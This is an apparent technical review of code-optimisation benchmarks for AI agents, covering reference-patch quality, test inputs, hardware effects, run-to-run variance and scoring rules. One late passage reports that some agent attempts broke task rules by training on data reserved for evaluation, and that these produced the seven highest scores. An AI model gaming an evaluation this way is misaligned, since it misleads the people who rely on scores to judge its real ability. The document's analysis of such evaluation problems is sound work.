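Some of the 1,345 tasks have no gain to find. Of the 1,136 tasks outside the manual sample, one of the two models used to sort them classified 272 as containing no meaningful change, and the other classified 296 that way.

Weak reference solutions probably explain many more of the tasks that showed no significant gain. With GPT-4o's tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code showed a significant gain in 178 of the 882 re-timed EffiBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code showed a significant gain in 454 of all 1,000 tasks, and many of these tasks therefore left room for improvement.

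EffiBench also has faulty data. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) used only 707 of EffiBench's 1,000 problems, because the benchmark's own solution to each of the other 293 failed at least one test.

The new tests also have faults. In one task, the agent wrote tests for a helper function in the base code, but the reference solution does all the work in the main function and has no helper, so the tests could not run on it. Even among the 209 tasks where people had identified a plausible improvement, more than half showed no significant gain with either set of tests.

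A large input can also be easy to process. If a list of a million numbers begins with three zeros, both programs for task 40 stop almost at once. Liu and colleagues use the example of testing whether a number is prime by trying possible divisors. A large random number usually has a small divisor, so the program finishes quickly, while a large prime takes much longer. Qiu and colleagues timed a slow but correct program on this problem and scored it on a scale where the expert's solution gets 1. The program scored 0.91 with random numbers and 0.17 with numbers the expert had chosen.

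*Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) describes a generator that looks for the conditions that make a program take its slow path, then builds inputs that meet them. These inputs slowed many more programs than those from EvalPerf, which mainly makes inputs longer. Tests generated using these conditions took nearly four times as many instructions to run as tests generated without them.

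### Whether such tests favour the reference solution

One objection to this approach is that almost any replacement will look good on inputs chosen because they slow down the base code. For example, if a sorting routine is fast on shuffled lists but very slow on lists already in order, testing only on ordered lists could make a new routine look hundreds of times faster, even though users with shuffled lists might notice no difference.

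Le's system avoids the worst form of this bias because it keeps or discards tests according to whether they run correctly, not how large a gain they show. The new tests also don't reward only the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions were significantly faster than the base code in 150 of the 1,538 tasks with the original tests, and in 698 with GPT-4o's tests. The number rose from 96 to 402 for GPT-4o-mini's solutions and from 80 to 262 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. However, the new tests could still favour any program that avoids the base code's particular weakness, and the share of tasks with a gain on such tests doesn't measure how often ordinary users would benefit.

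*TRACE* (2026), which measures the speed of code that models translate between languages, offers a partial remedy. Its generator keeps an input only if reference programs in C++, Java and Python all run it and give the same output. It then selects the inputs that take the most time and memory across all three. An input that is demanding for several programs is less likely to be demanding only because of a quirk in one of them.

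The choice of tasks can also bias the results. To build EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues sampled solutions from 21 models and kept only tasks where those solutions fell into at least four groups by speed. EvalPerf is therefore good at separating models like those 21, but it excludes any task for which all of them wrote the same slow program. A new agent that found a fast program for such a task would get no credit.

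Qiu and colleagues set Enamel's difficulty levels by input size. For the Fibonacci numbers, the smallest tests require computing at most the 10th number, and the largest up to the 10,000th. Simple recursion is good enough for the smallest tests, but the largest need a much better algorithm. The benchmark combines the levels into a weighted average, so the score depends on the weights. Increasing the weight of the easiest timed level from 1 to 5 raises GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.428 to 0.498. Publishing a separate score for each level would avoid choosing weights and let readers look at the input sizes closest to their own.

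## Whether reference speedups survive a change of machine

Demanding inputs can reveal a patch's speedup on one machine, but the speedup may be larger or smaller on another, because new hardware rarely helps the original and patched code equally.

### How hardware changes a speedup

A faster machine changes a speedup only if it accelerates the base code and the changed code by different factors. If it runs both in half the time, the ratio of their times stays the same.

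One cause is the instruction set, the list of operations that a processor can carry out. Many server processors have AVX-512 instructions, which can work on sixteen 32-bit numbers at once, while the older AVX2 instructions work on eight. A patch that uses AVX-512 may be very fast on these processors, but the program will crash on a processor without AVX-512 unless it also contains an ordinary version of the same routine.

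A speedup can also depend on cache size. Suppose a patch shrinks the data a program keeps returning to from 60 MB to 20 MB. With a 32 MB cache, only the patched code's data fits, so the gain may be large. Much of that gain disappears with a 256 MB cache, which is big enough for both versions, or an 8 MB cache, which is too small for either.

The number of cores limits how much a program can gain from parallel work. If a patch divides 90% of a program's work perfectly among the available cores, the speedup is 4.7× on 8 cores and 8.8× on 64. On a single core, the program gains nothing and may run slightly slower because dividing the work adds overhead.

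Memory bandwidth can change which of two patches is faster. If a program computes and fetches data at the same time, its runtime is the longer of the two times. Machine B, for example, might have the same processor as machine A but twice the bandwidth.

| Version | Computing, both machines | Fetching data, A | Fetching data, B | Runtime on A | Runtime on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base code | 10 s | 4 s | 2 s | 10 s | 10 s |
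| Developer's patch | 2 s | 4 s | 2 s | 4 s (2.5×) | 2 s (5×) |
| Agent's patch | 4 s | 2 s | 1 s | 4 s (2.5×) | 4 s (2.5×) |

The agent's patch and the developer's patch run equally fast on machine A, but with the same code on machine B, the developer's patch is twice as fast as the agent's.

Build and runtime settings also affect speed, and they often change with the machine. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 32 optimisation tasks drawn mostly from scientific applications. When only these settings were varied for GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, the speedup of the same source code ranged from 0.29× to 2.12×. In QiboTN, which simulates quantum circuits, one change gave a speedup of 1.01× on its own and 6.4× once another change was in place. A patch's speedup can therefore vary even on one machine. *Accelerate Bench* scores all the agents' final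 programs on the same machine, which makes the comparison between agents fairer but doesn't show how fast the programs would run on other machines.

### Replaying 740 reference patches

Chen and colleagues tested how well the speedups from reference patches carry over to different machines. They ran the patches from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency on four types of Google Cloud machine, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory.

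| Machine type | Processor | Google Cloud release |
|---|---|---|
| n2-standard-64 | Intel Cascade Lake | 2019 |
| n2d-standard-64 | AMD Milan | 2021 |
| n4-standard-64 | Intel Emerald Rapids | 2024 |
| n4d-standard-64 | AMD Turin | 2025 |

They ran every patch in three rounds on each machine type, for twelve replays per patch, and kept each benchmark's own workloads and inclusion rule. The GSO and SWE-fficiency teams reported using the oldest type, so for those two benchmarks, three of the twelve replays repeat the original measurement on the same kind of machine and the other nine change the processor.

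| Result in all twelve replays | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Runs and gives a usable result | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Reference patch is faster than the base code | 91 (89%) | 48 (34%) | 470 (94%) |
| Reference patch meets the inclusion rule | 39 (38%) | 11 (8%) | 411 (83%) |

Only six tasks failed the first check, and hardware clearly caused just one of the failures. The two SWE-Perf tasks lacked software they needed. In GSO, one task depended on missing external data, one could not decode an image, one failed its check that the results were equivalent, and one used processor instructions not available on every machine. This last task may explain why the AMD Milan machine completed 98 GSO tasks and the other three completed 99 each, since Milan is the only one of the four processors without AVX-512.

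The later checks removed far more tasks, but the two benchmarks lost most of them for different reasons. SWE-Perf lost 90 tasks because the reference patch at least once failed to beat the base code. GSO lost only seven for that reason, and another 52 because the reference patch, though always faster than the base code, did not always meet the inclusion rule.

The machines were fairly similar. All four processors belong to the x86 family, and the number of virtual processors and the amount of memory stayed the same. A patch that passed every replay might still lose its speedup on a laptop, a small cloud machine or an ARM processor.

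### Why SWE-Perf and GSO lose so many tasks

To compare the gains with the variation between replays, Chen and colleagues converted the results to runtime changes, then calculated each task's standard deviation across its replays. The table gives the median for each benchmark, with the runtime change also expressed as a speedup.

| Benchmark | Median runtime change | Equivalent speedup | Median standard deviation | Standard deviation relative to change |
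|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.20% | 2.18× | 3.81 points | 0.07 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.0003× | 1.41 points | 43.23 |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.04% | 2.27× | 2.41 points | 0.04 |

SWE-Perf's results vary least between replays, yet it loses the largest share of its tasks because its typical gain is close to zero. A shift of 1.41 percentage points easily turns a gain of 0.03% into a loss, but it makes little difference to a gain of 54%. For 101 of the 138 tasks, the median runtime change was within five percentage points of zero.

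SWE-Perf's small gains are well established, but the low variation does not prove that its timings are steady. The runtime changes for GSO and SWE-fficiency come from ordinary speedups, while those for SWE-Perf are minimum gains, which are zero unless the difference is significant. A patch with no effect will therefore score zero in most replays even if the timings are very noisy.

The small gains are hard to explain. Chen and colleagues point to the reliance on existing unit tests and the low 5% threshold for accepting a gain. Light tests can explain a small gain, but these same tests had shown minimum gains above 5% when He and colleagues built the benchmark. Some of those original gains were probably selection effects, for instance because the machine happened to be busier while the base code ran. Differences in hardware or software setup may also have contributed.

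GSO needs another explanation, since its typical reference patch more than halves the runtime. The likely reason is that GSO's inclusion rule applies to each performance test separately, whereas the table gives one number per task. Suppose a patch makes four tests three times as fast and a fifth 1.21 times as fast. The overall gain is large, but if the fifth test's speedup drops by 1%, it falls below the required 1.2× and the whole task fails. Some tests probably also entered GSO because a lucky timing put them just above the threshold, and these could fail when timed again, even on the original type of machine.

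### What it takes to pass all twelve replays

A task that usually passes can easily fail once in twelve attempts. Suppose that every GSO task has a 92% chance of meeting the inclusion rule in any one replay, and that the replays are independent. The chance of passing all of them is

0.92¹² ≈ 0.37.

About 38 of the 102 tasks would then pass in every replay, almost exactly the 39 that Chen and colleagues found. But about 94 would pass in a typical single replay, so their result does not show that most replays failed.

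Treating the twelve replays as independent is unrealistic. The three rounds on one type of machine share a processor design, an instruction set and cache sizes, so a patch that fails in the first round is more likely to fail in the next two. Tasks also differ in how likely they are to pass. A reference patch with a speedup of 5× on every test will almost always pass, while one with a test near 1.2× may fail about half the time. The four GSO tasks that did not run properly on every machine could not pass all twelve replays.

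The number of tasks that pass a typical replay could therefore be much lower than 94. These three simplified cases would all leave 39 tasks at the end:

| Assumption about the twelve replays | GSO tasks that pass a typical replay |
|---|---|
| All twelve are independent | 94 (92%) |
| Rounds on the same machine type always agree, and machine types are independent | 80 (79%) |
| A task passes either every replay or none | 39 (38%) |

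The truth is probably between the first case and the last. Counting the passes separately for each machine type would narrow the range, and would also show how many GSO tasks failed on the type that the benchmark's designers used. Those failures would not be evidence about a change of hardware, because the original result did not recur under similar conditions. Chen and colleagues have released their data, so this count should be possible.

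The same arithmetic does not explain why so few SWE-Perf tasks pass every replay. If replays were independent and all tasks were equally likely to pass, a pass rate of 81% per replay would leave about 11 of the 140 tasks passing every time, but only about two of the 138 usable tasks would fail at least half of their replays. In fact, the 101 tasks with a median gain within five percentage points of zero must have missed the required 5% gain in at least half of theirs. Most of SWE-Perf's reference patches therefore fail even in an ordinary replay.

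SWE-fficiency does well even by this strict standard. The same 411 tasks passed every replay, so at least 83% of its tasks passed in each one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule "may undercount usable tasks", but prefer to keep unstable reference patches out of their later analyses. That is a good reason to use the 461 replay-valid tasks as a cautious subset, but a weaker reason to treat the other 279 as defective.

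Discarding the unstable tasks also makes the results less precise. If an agent succeeds on 40% of GSO tasks, the standard error from sampling tasks is about 5 percentage points with 102 tasks and 8 points with 39. The smaller set would also favour optimisations with large gains, and agents may not be equally good at finding small ones. Where possible, giving the unstable tasks heavier workloads would be better than discarding them. Chen and colleagues recommend checking that workloads in future benchmarks stress the optimised code enough and that the speedups from reference patches clearly exceed the noise.

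### Timing the reference patch on the same machine

Shetty and colleagues expected speedups to change with the hardware. They timed agents' patches on three machines, with 16, 32 and 64 cores, and found that the speedups could be quite different. However, they report that GSO's success rate was unaffected as long as each task had enough computing resources. They attribute this to GSO timing the agent's patch and the developer's patch on the same machine, so that differences between machines affect both.

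This works well when the two patches speed up the program in the same way. If both replace a slow algorithm with the same faster one, a larger cache or a wider memory connection should help them about equally. If the patches work differently, the result can depend on the machine. In the example with machines A and B, the agent's patch matches the developer's speed on machine A and succeeds, but reaches only half the developer's speed on machine B and fails.

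The test on three machines is limited evidence against this problem. Agents rarely succeeded on GSO at the time, so a change of machine could reverse only a few successes. The best agents now succeed far more often, and some of their patches may be close to the 95% threshold. Grading those patches again on several machines would be useful. Chen and colleagues changed the machine only for the reference patches, so their replay does not show how many agents' results would change.

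A task also becomes too easy when its reference patch loses most of its speedup on a new machine. Suppose the patch's speedup over the base code is 1.3× on one machine and 1.04× on another. On the second machine, the unchanged base code runs at 96% of the patch's speed, so an agent that did nothing would meet GSO's speed criterion. In SWE-fficiency, the same agent's SpeedUp Ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.96. Re-timing the reference patch on the new machine does not prevent this, because the patch is only slightly faster than the base code there.

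### Moving agents' code to a second machine

Budanaz and colleagues tested a much larger change of hardware on agents' code. Agents running on three open-weight models had rewritten short loops for an AMD MI300A, which combines x86 processor cores with a graphics processor. The researchers regraded the final programs and retimed the baseline on an Nvidia GH200, which has 72 ARM cores and a different graphics processor. The baseline was a parallel version of each loop compiled with Numba, a tool that turns Python into machine code.

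Before grading, Budanaz and colleagues set aside programs that relied on features of the original device, including C programs with x86 intrinsics (functions that correspond to particular x86 instructions) and programs for graphics processors that used AMD-only features. The last column of the table counts these programs as failures, which Budanaz and colleagues do not do.

| Language | Skipped as device-specific | Correct among the rest | Rank correlation of speedups | Change in average speedup | Correct among all programs |
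|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.61× | 70% |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40× | 93% |
| HIP (graphics processor) | 25% | 95% | 0.84 | 1.16× | 71% |
| Triton (graphics processor) | 4% | 98% | 0.95 | 1.09× | 94% |

On the new machine, 583 of 592 portable programs in C and Fortran gave correct results, as did 493 of 512 for graphics processors. The 93% for Fortran is less certain than the other rates because it is based on fewer programs. The combined rate for C and Fortran is so close to the 99% for C that at most about a hundred of the 592 programs can be in Fortran.

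The 93–99% range covers only programs that had already passed a portability check. Among all the C programs, only about 70% both avoided x86-only code and gave correct results on the second machine. Chen's team instead counted tasks that would not run as failures, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

The rank correlation measures how similarly the two machines rank the kernels by speedup. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Values of 0.84 and above show that large gains mostly remained large. But speedups on these loops range from about 1× to more than 30×, so the ranking can stay much the same even if many individual speedups change by half. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the optimisations are real, but it does not show that a patch just above GSO's 95% threshold would stay above it on the other machine.

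The average speedup of the C programs rose by a factor of 1.61 on the new machine. Budanaz and colleagues attribute this to the agents' code using the 72 cores better than the Numba baseline did. Someone who compared one agent's score from the first machine with another agent's score from the second could easily mistake this for a difference in skill. Timing the baseline again on the new machine doesn't remove the effect, because the baseline scaled poorly.

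### Whether hardware-specific code should count

Much real optimisation depends on a particular kind of processor. Seven of GSO's tasks come from Pillow-SIMD, a version of Pillow built around instructions that process several values at once. A benchmark that gave no credit for such code would also reject some work by expert developers.

An agent should be judged on the task it was given. HPCAgent-Bench gives the agent a particular device and grades the program on that device, so an agent that uses x86 intrinsics has done its task. When Budanaz and colleagues move such a program to an ARM machine, they reasonably treat it as non-portable rather than wrong.

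The tasks in the repository benchmarks, by contrast, require a faster program without specifying a target processor, as Chen and colleagues point out. Many people use NumPy on ARM laptops, and a patch that stopped it from building there would be seriously flawed, however fast it ran on a server. Under GSO's prompt, the agent must keep the library functionally equivalent, but a grader that uses only x86 machines cannot detect this kind of failure.

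Numerical libraries often solve the problem by including several versions of a routine. The program checks which instructions the processor has and runs the fastest version it supports, or an ordinary one if it lacks the special instructions. An agent could write its patch this way, and the patch would then deserve full credit for its speedup on processors with those instructions.

A benchmark could encourage this by naming the machine on which it measures speed and also running each patch on a second kind of processor, where the patch would only have to give correct results and run no slower than the base code. The timing check matters because some code is tuned to one machine without using special instructions. For instance, a patch that always starts 64 threads may give correct results on a four-core laptop but run slower than the code it replaced.

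## How much one agent varies between identical attempts

A second attempt by the same agent produces different code because language models generate each word partly at random. One attempt may replace a slow algorithm while another only tidies a loop, and the two speedups will then differ no matter how carefully they are timed. Regrading a finished patch, on the same machine or a new one, doesn't capture this variation because it times the same code again.

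### Twenty attempts at each of four kernels

Budanaz and colleagues measured this variation with an *A/A study*, which repeats an identical setup to see how much results differ by chance. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and OSS-120B, attempted four HPCAgent-Bench kernels 20 times each at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 1 the model samples words according to their probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. The table gives the range of speedups, with the median in brackets.

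| Kernel | Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kmp | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.51–99.5× (9.65×) | 1.83–10.9× (4.19×) |
| kmp | OSS-120B | 0.85–11.2× (2.22×) | 1.00–70.3× (2.57×) |
| addusxx_g | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.94–15.4× (5.82×) | 2.69–10.7× (6.08×) |
| addusxx_g | OSS-120B | 0.98–3.22× (2.77×) | 1.02–3.06× (2.78×) |
| scan_affine_decay | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04–2.00× (0.99×) | 0.44–4.22× (0.82×) |
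| scan_affine_decay | OSS-120B | 0.99–0.99× (0.99×) | 0.99–1.00× (0.99×) |
| gelu | Qwen3.8-27B | 1.07–1.45× (1.33×) | 0.78–1.26× (1.14×) |
| gelu | OSS-120B | 0.71–0.98× (0.76×) | 0.60–0.96× (0.74×) |

The widest range is on kmp, which takes its name from the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method of searching a text for a pattern. At temperature 1, Qwen3.8-27B's programs ran anywhere from half as fast as the baseline to almost 100 times as fast. The final programs show why:

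| What Qwen3.8-27B's program did | Attempts | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook Knuth–Morris–Pratt | 5 | 0.90× |
| The same idea without branches | 3 | 4.17× |
| Looked up several symbols at once | 4 | 10.6× |
| Looked up several symbols at once, on several threads | 4 | 79.4× |
| Packed symbols into bits and compared many at once | 3 | 11.1× |
| Packed symbols into bits, on several threads | 1 | 97.8× |

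Dividing the search among threads made the better algorithms another seven to nine times faster, but only five of the 20 attempts used threads. The model can clearly write a threaded search, yet a benchmark that gave it one attempt would have had a one in four chance of showing this.

Timing noise explains almost none of the variation between identical attempts. On scan_affine_decay, where each value in a sequence depends on the one before, all 20 of OSS-120B's attempts at temperature 1 scored 0.99×. Qwen3.8-27B's attempts, scored by the same grader, ranged from 0.04× to 2.00×.

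Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably reduce this variation. It narrowed the relative spread in four of the eight combinations of kernel and model but widened it in three, including OSS-120B on kmp. A model's output can still vary at temperature 0 because a busy server may group requests differently, which changes the rounding in the model's calculations. The timings an agent reads while optimising code are another source of variation, because they differ slightly from run to run.

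The spread on gelu, a neural-network function, was small. Budanaz and colleagues attribute this to a baseline that already ran in parallel, which left the agents to tune the code rather than restructure it. If that is right, an agent's scores will vary most on tasks where a big improvement is possible but easy to miss, which are also the tasks that a benchmark of optimisation skill most needs.

### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

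Speedups multiply, so their spread is easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of an agent's speedup across identical attempts. A σ of 0.41 means a typical attempt is within a factor of about 1.5 of the agent's usual speedup, since e^0.41 ≈ 1.5. With a σ of 1.09, the factor is about 3.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same n tasks once, and both have the same σ. The smallest real difference that the comparison can be expected to detect follows in four steps:

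1. On one task, the difference between the two log speedups has a standard deviation of √2·σ, because both attempts vary.
2. Averaging over n tasks reduces this to √2·σ/√n.
3. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of 1.96 times that amount. To pass the test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 times, which makes 2.8 in all.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a speed ratio of

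exp(2.8 · √2 · σ / √n).

Budanaz and colleagues combine each model's results at temperature 1 into a σ of 0.41 for OSS-120B and 1.09 for Qwen3.8-27B. With 40 kernels, the smallest detectable ratios are 1.3× and 2.0×. The same formula gives these values for other numbers of tasks:

| Tasks, one attempt each | σ = 0.41 | σ = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6× | 3.5× |
| 40 | 1.3× | 2.0× |
| 100 | 1.2× | 1.5× |
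| 500 | 1.1× | 1.2× |

These values are rough, because each σ comes from only four kernels. For Qwen3.8-27B, kmp alone contributes more than 60% of the variance, and leaving it out would lower the 2.0× to 1.6×. In the comparisons that Budanaz and colleagues ran with this model on 40 kernels, the smallest detectable ratio ranged from 1.10× to 2.19×. Both extremes come from the same kernels and programming language, but the agent could score its drafts only in the 1.10× case.

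The formula also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. One agent may be better at numerical loops and another at text processing, so the average difference between them depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Adding tasks reduces this uncertainty, but running more attempts at the same tasks does not.

Scores that count successes also vary between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks, using three models and two agent frameworks. The success rate from a single run through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

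GSO has about a fifth as many tasks. If its tasks were equally unpredictable, the standard deviation would be at least 3.3 points for a single run and at least 4.7 points for the gap between two agents. A five-point lead on GSO could easily be luck. Shetty and colleagues made three attempts per task to estimate Opt@1 in their own experiments, which would lower the 3.3-point minimum to 1.9 points.

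### Twelve tasks with one attempt each

PERFOPT-Bench has 12 tasks, and Cui and colleagues ran each agent stack once on each. If the stacks vary between runs as little as OSS-120B does, one stack's geometric mean speedup has to be about 1.6 times another's before the benchmark can reliably distinguish them. If they vary as much as Qwen3.8-27B does, it has to be 3.5 times the other's. The top five of the seven stacks have mean speedups between 6.7× and 9.9×. The highest is only 1.5 times the lowest, so the benchmark can't reliably distinguish these five even if they vary as little as OSS-120B.

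Cui and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which one session worked on a task, wrote a summary, and handed both the code and the summary to a fresh session. The first round of each sequence is an ordinary attempt, and it can be set beside the main result for the same stack and task:

| Stack and task | Main result | First rounds in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, task 5 | 23.2× | 1.65×, 2.39× |
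| Codex with GPT-5.5, task 5 | 2.97× | 1.57×, 1.80× |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, task 8 | 12.98× | 9.60×, 10.39× |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, task 8 | 11.45× | 7.78×, 10.76× |

The tenfold difference in the first row may not be between identical attempts. Cui and colleagues do not confirm that the pilot ran under the same conditions as the main experiment, and the other rows give some reason to doubt that it did. The main result is the highest of the three in every row, which would happen by chance about once in 81 times if all the attempts were equivalent.

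The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the gap too. Cui and colleagues picked task 5 for the pilot because the two stacks had scored so differently on it. When a task is picked for its large gap, it is likely that the higher-scoring stack was lucky, the lower-scoring one was unlucky, or both. In the pilot's first rounds, the two stacks scored about the same on task 5.

Whatever the cause, the 23.2× result strongly affects an average of only 12. Replacing it with 2.39× would lower the average for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 from 6.7× to 5.5× and move the agent from fifth place to sixth, below OpenCode with Kimi-K2.6. Cui and colleagues leave repeated attempts to future work.

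With k attempts per task, n·k replaces n in the formula. Detecting a 1.2× difference on a benchmark of 12 tasks then takes about 7 attempts per task if σ is 0.41, and 47 if σ is 1.09.

### Changing the agent framework but not the model

Cui and colleagues also rely on single attempts when they argue that the whole agent stack deserves credit. With GPT-5.5 as the model, OpenCode averaged 9.2× and Codex 7.8× on the 11 tasks that both completed, and OpenCode won seven of them. Most of this gap comes from task 5, without which the averages are 9.0× and 8.6×.

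With Opus 4.7, OpenCode averaged a 7.4× speedup and Claude Code 6.7×. This gap also depends on one task, a text processor that OpenCode made 23.5 times as fast and Claude Code hardly improved. Without that task, Claude Code leads 7.9× to 6.7×.

Calculated from the task-by-task results, the standard 95% interval for the ratio between frameworks runs from about 0.9 to 1.6 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.6 to 2.2 for Opus 4.7. Both intervals include 1, so neither comparison shows that one framework is better overall. The framework may still matter a great deal on particular tasks.

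Budanaz and colleagues tested frameworks on 20 kernels and drew more cautious conclusions. With results pooled over two models, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands produced code 1.14 times as fast as Claude Code's, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.38. In one comparison, mini-SWE-agent's code was 1.48 times as fast, but that result was also inconclusive. The clearest effect was on cost. OSS-120B used 2.2 times as many price-weighted tokens in OpenHands as in Claude Code.

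Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a different kind of task, with far more repetition, in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had agents improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each result by its AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights that the agents never saw. They tested three frameworks with two models each, and ran 52 attempts per combination.

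This task measures accuracy rather than speed, but it is useful here because it has almost no measurement noise. Retraining a finished program changed its AUC by at most about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked. Identical attempts by a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, even excluding attempts that broke the task's rules. That is larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst of the six averages.

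When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two frameworks on the same model using three attempts each, the weaker framework came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws. Reliably detecting the largest gap between two frameworks on the same model would take about 66 attempts per framework.

With this many attempts, some evidence of a framework effect appeared. Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average AUC by 0.0152 in the pi framework, but by only 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. OpenCode had the highest average with the smaller model and pi with the larger one. The researchers chose these contrasts after seeing the data, and pi's extra gain was no longer clear on flights from a later year. Still, the result supports Cui and colleagues' practice of crediting the whole agent stack, although their own single attempts could not establish a framework effect.

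### Processor and memory limits

Benchmarks usually run each agent in a container, an isolated environment with a set share of the machine's processors and memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, was 6 percentage points higher with no limits on these resources than with strict ones. The model, framework and tasks stayed the same.

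Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the memory recommended for the task, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources reduced this to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, apparently because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether then raised the success rate by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points. Without limits, the extra resources seem to have helped agents solve tasks, for instance by letting them install large software packages.

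The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers publish the resources guaranteed to each container and the limit at which it is killed. It also recommends that readers distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

Neither of these benchmarks scores speed, and resources could well matter more in one that does. An agent whose container has a single core would see no gain from a threaded version of kmp and might throw it away, even if the grader later timed programs on 64 cores. Speed benchmarks should therefore report the resources available both while the agent works and during grading.

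### What several attempts add

GSO's second score, Opt@K, is the share of tasks on which at least one of K attempts succeeds. Shetty and colleagues measured it in 2025 with o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both weak by current standards. The score rose from under 4% with one attempt to over 12% with eight, with diminishing returns after that, according to their project page.

If every attempt at every task had a 4% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed on 28% of the tasks. The observed figure is much lower, which suggests that the agents had a fair chance on a few tasks and almost none on the rest. Repeated attempts help on those few tasks, where the agent can find the optimisation but often doesn't.

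Several short attempts also did better than one long attempt. Eight attempts of at most 50 steps succeeded on 8.8% of tasks with o4-mini and 11.8% with Claude, compared with 2.0% and 5.0% for one attempt of up to 400 steps. Three quarters of attempts stopped before 100 steps even when the limit was 200 or more.

Unlike Opt@1, Opt@K measures what a user could get by running the agent several times and keeping the fastest correct patch, so the two should never appear in the same ranking. Working this way is realistic because users can time the patches too. On kmp, three attempts by Qwen3.8-27B would include at least one threaded program 58% of the time, and ten attempts would 94% of the time. But each extra attempt is another chance for a lucky timing to push a patch over GSO's 95% threshold, so the winning patch should be timed again.

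In the pilot by Cui and colleagues, the second session improved on the first in all eight sequences, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. The second session had a summary, but it also started from the first session's code and added more working time. The researchers did not test a second session without the summary or a single session of the same total length, and they accept that the summary may not have caused the improvement.

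Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that running an agent several times and keeping the best attempt mainly protects against a bad result. Choosing the best of ten attempts by their scores on data the agents could see raised the 5th percentile of AUC on the hidden flights by 0.0240, but the 95th by only 0.0076. They first rejected attempts that broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Only ten of the 312 attempts broke the rules, but these included the seven highest scores.

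## How scoring rules turn timings into rankings

A leaderboard shows one number per agent, but the grader may have timed hundreds of patches to produce it. The rule that combines the timings determines how much a fast patch on one task can make up for a bad one on another. Two benchmarks can therefore rank the same agents differently even if both measure every patch perfectly.

### Success at a threshold

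GSO counts successes. If an agent makes one attempt at each of N tasks, its score is

Opt@1 = 100 × (number of tasks where the patch is correct and S ≥ 0.95) / N.

S is the speed of the agent's patch relative to the developer's. On each performance test, the grader divides the runtime of the developer's version by the runtime of the agent's version, which gives a ratio s. It then takes the harmonic mean of the n ratios:

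S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it is hard to raise with one very fast result. If a patch runs one test at a tenth of the developer's speed and another at 1,000 times that speed, the geometric mean is 10 but the harmonic mean is only 0.2. On a task with five tests, a patch that runs one test at half the developer's speed must run the other four about 23% faster than the developer's version to succeed. If it runs one test at less than 19% of the developer's speed, it fails however fast it runs the other four.

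The 95% threshold is easy to miss. Shetty and colleagues also describe a success more loosely, as a patch that matches or exceeds the developer's performance, and Chen and colleagues use the same description when they set out the formula. The difference is important because of measurement noise. Suppose that the two runtimes being compared each have independent noise of 3%. Their ratio then has noise of about 4.2%, and the chances of success are as follows:

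| True speed relative to the developer's patch | Passes a 95% threshold | Passes an exact-match threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | under 1% |
| 95% | 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 89% | 50% |
| 105% | 99% | 87% |

An agent that finds the same optimisation as the developer will often produce a patch that runs at almost exactly the same speed. Such a patch misses the 95% threshold about 11% of the time and an exact-match threshold half the time. Out of 20 such patches, about two would fail under GSO's actual rule (the 95% threshold) and about ten under the looser description (an exact match).

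More careful timing makes the result for a patch as fast as the developer's more reliable only under GSO's 95% threshold. If the noise falls to 1%, such a patch misses that threshold about once in 7,000 comparisons, but it still fails half the time under a rule that requires it to at least match the developer's speed. Under GSO's threshold, the patches that pass half the time are those that are truly 5% slower than the developer's, and fewer patches are likely to have that speed.

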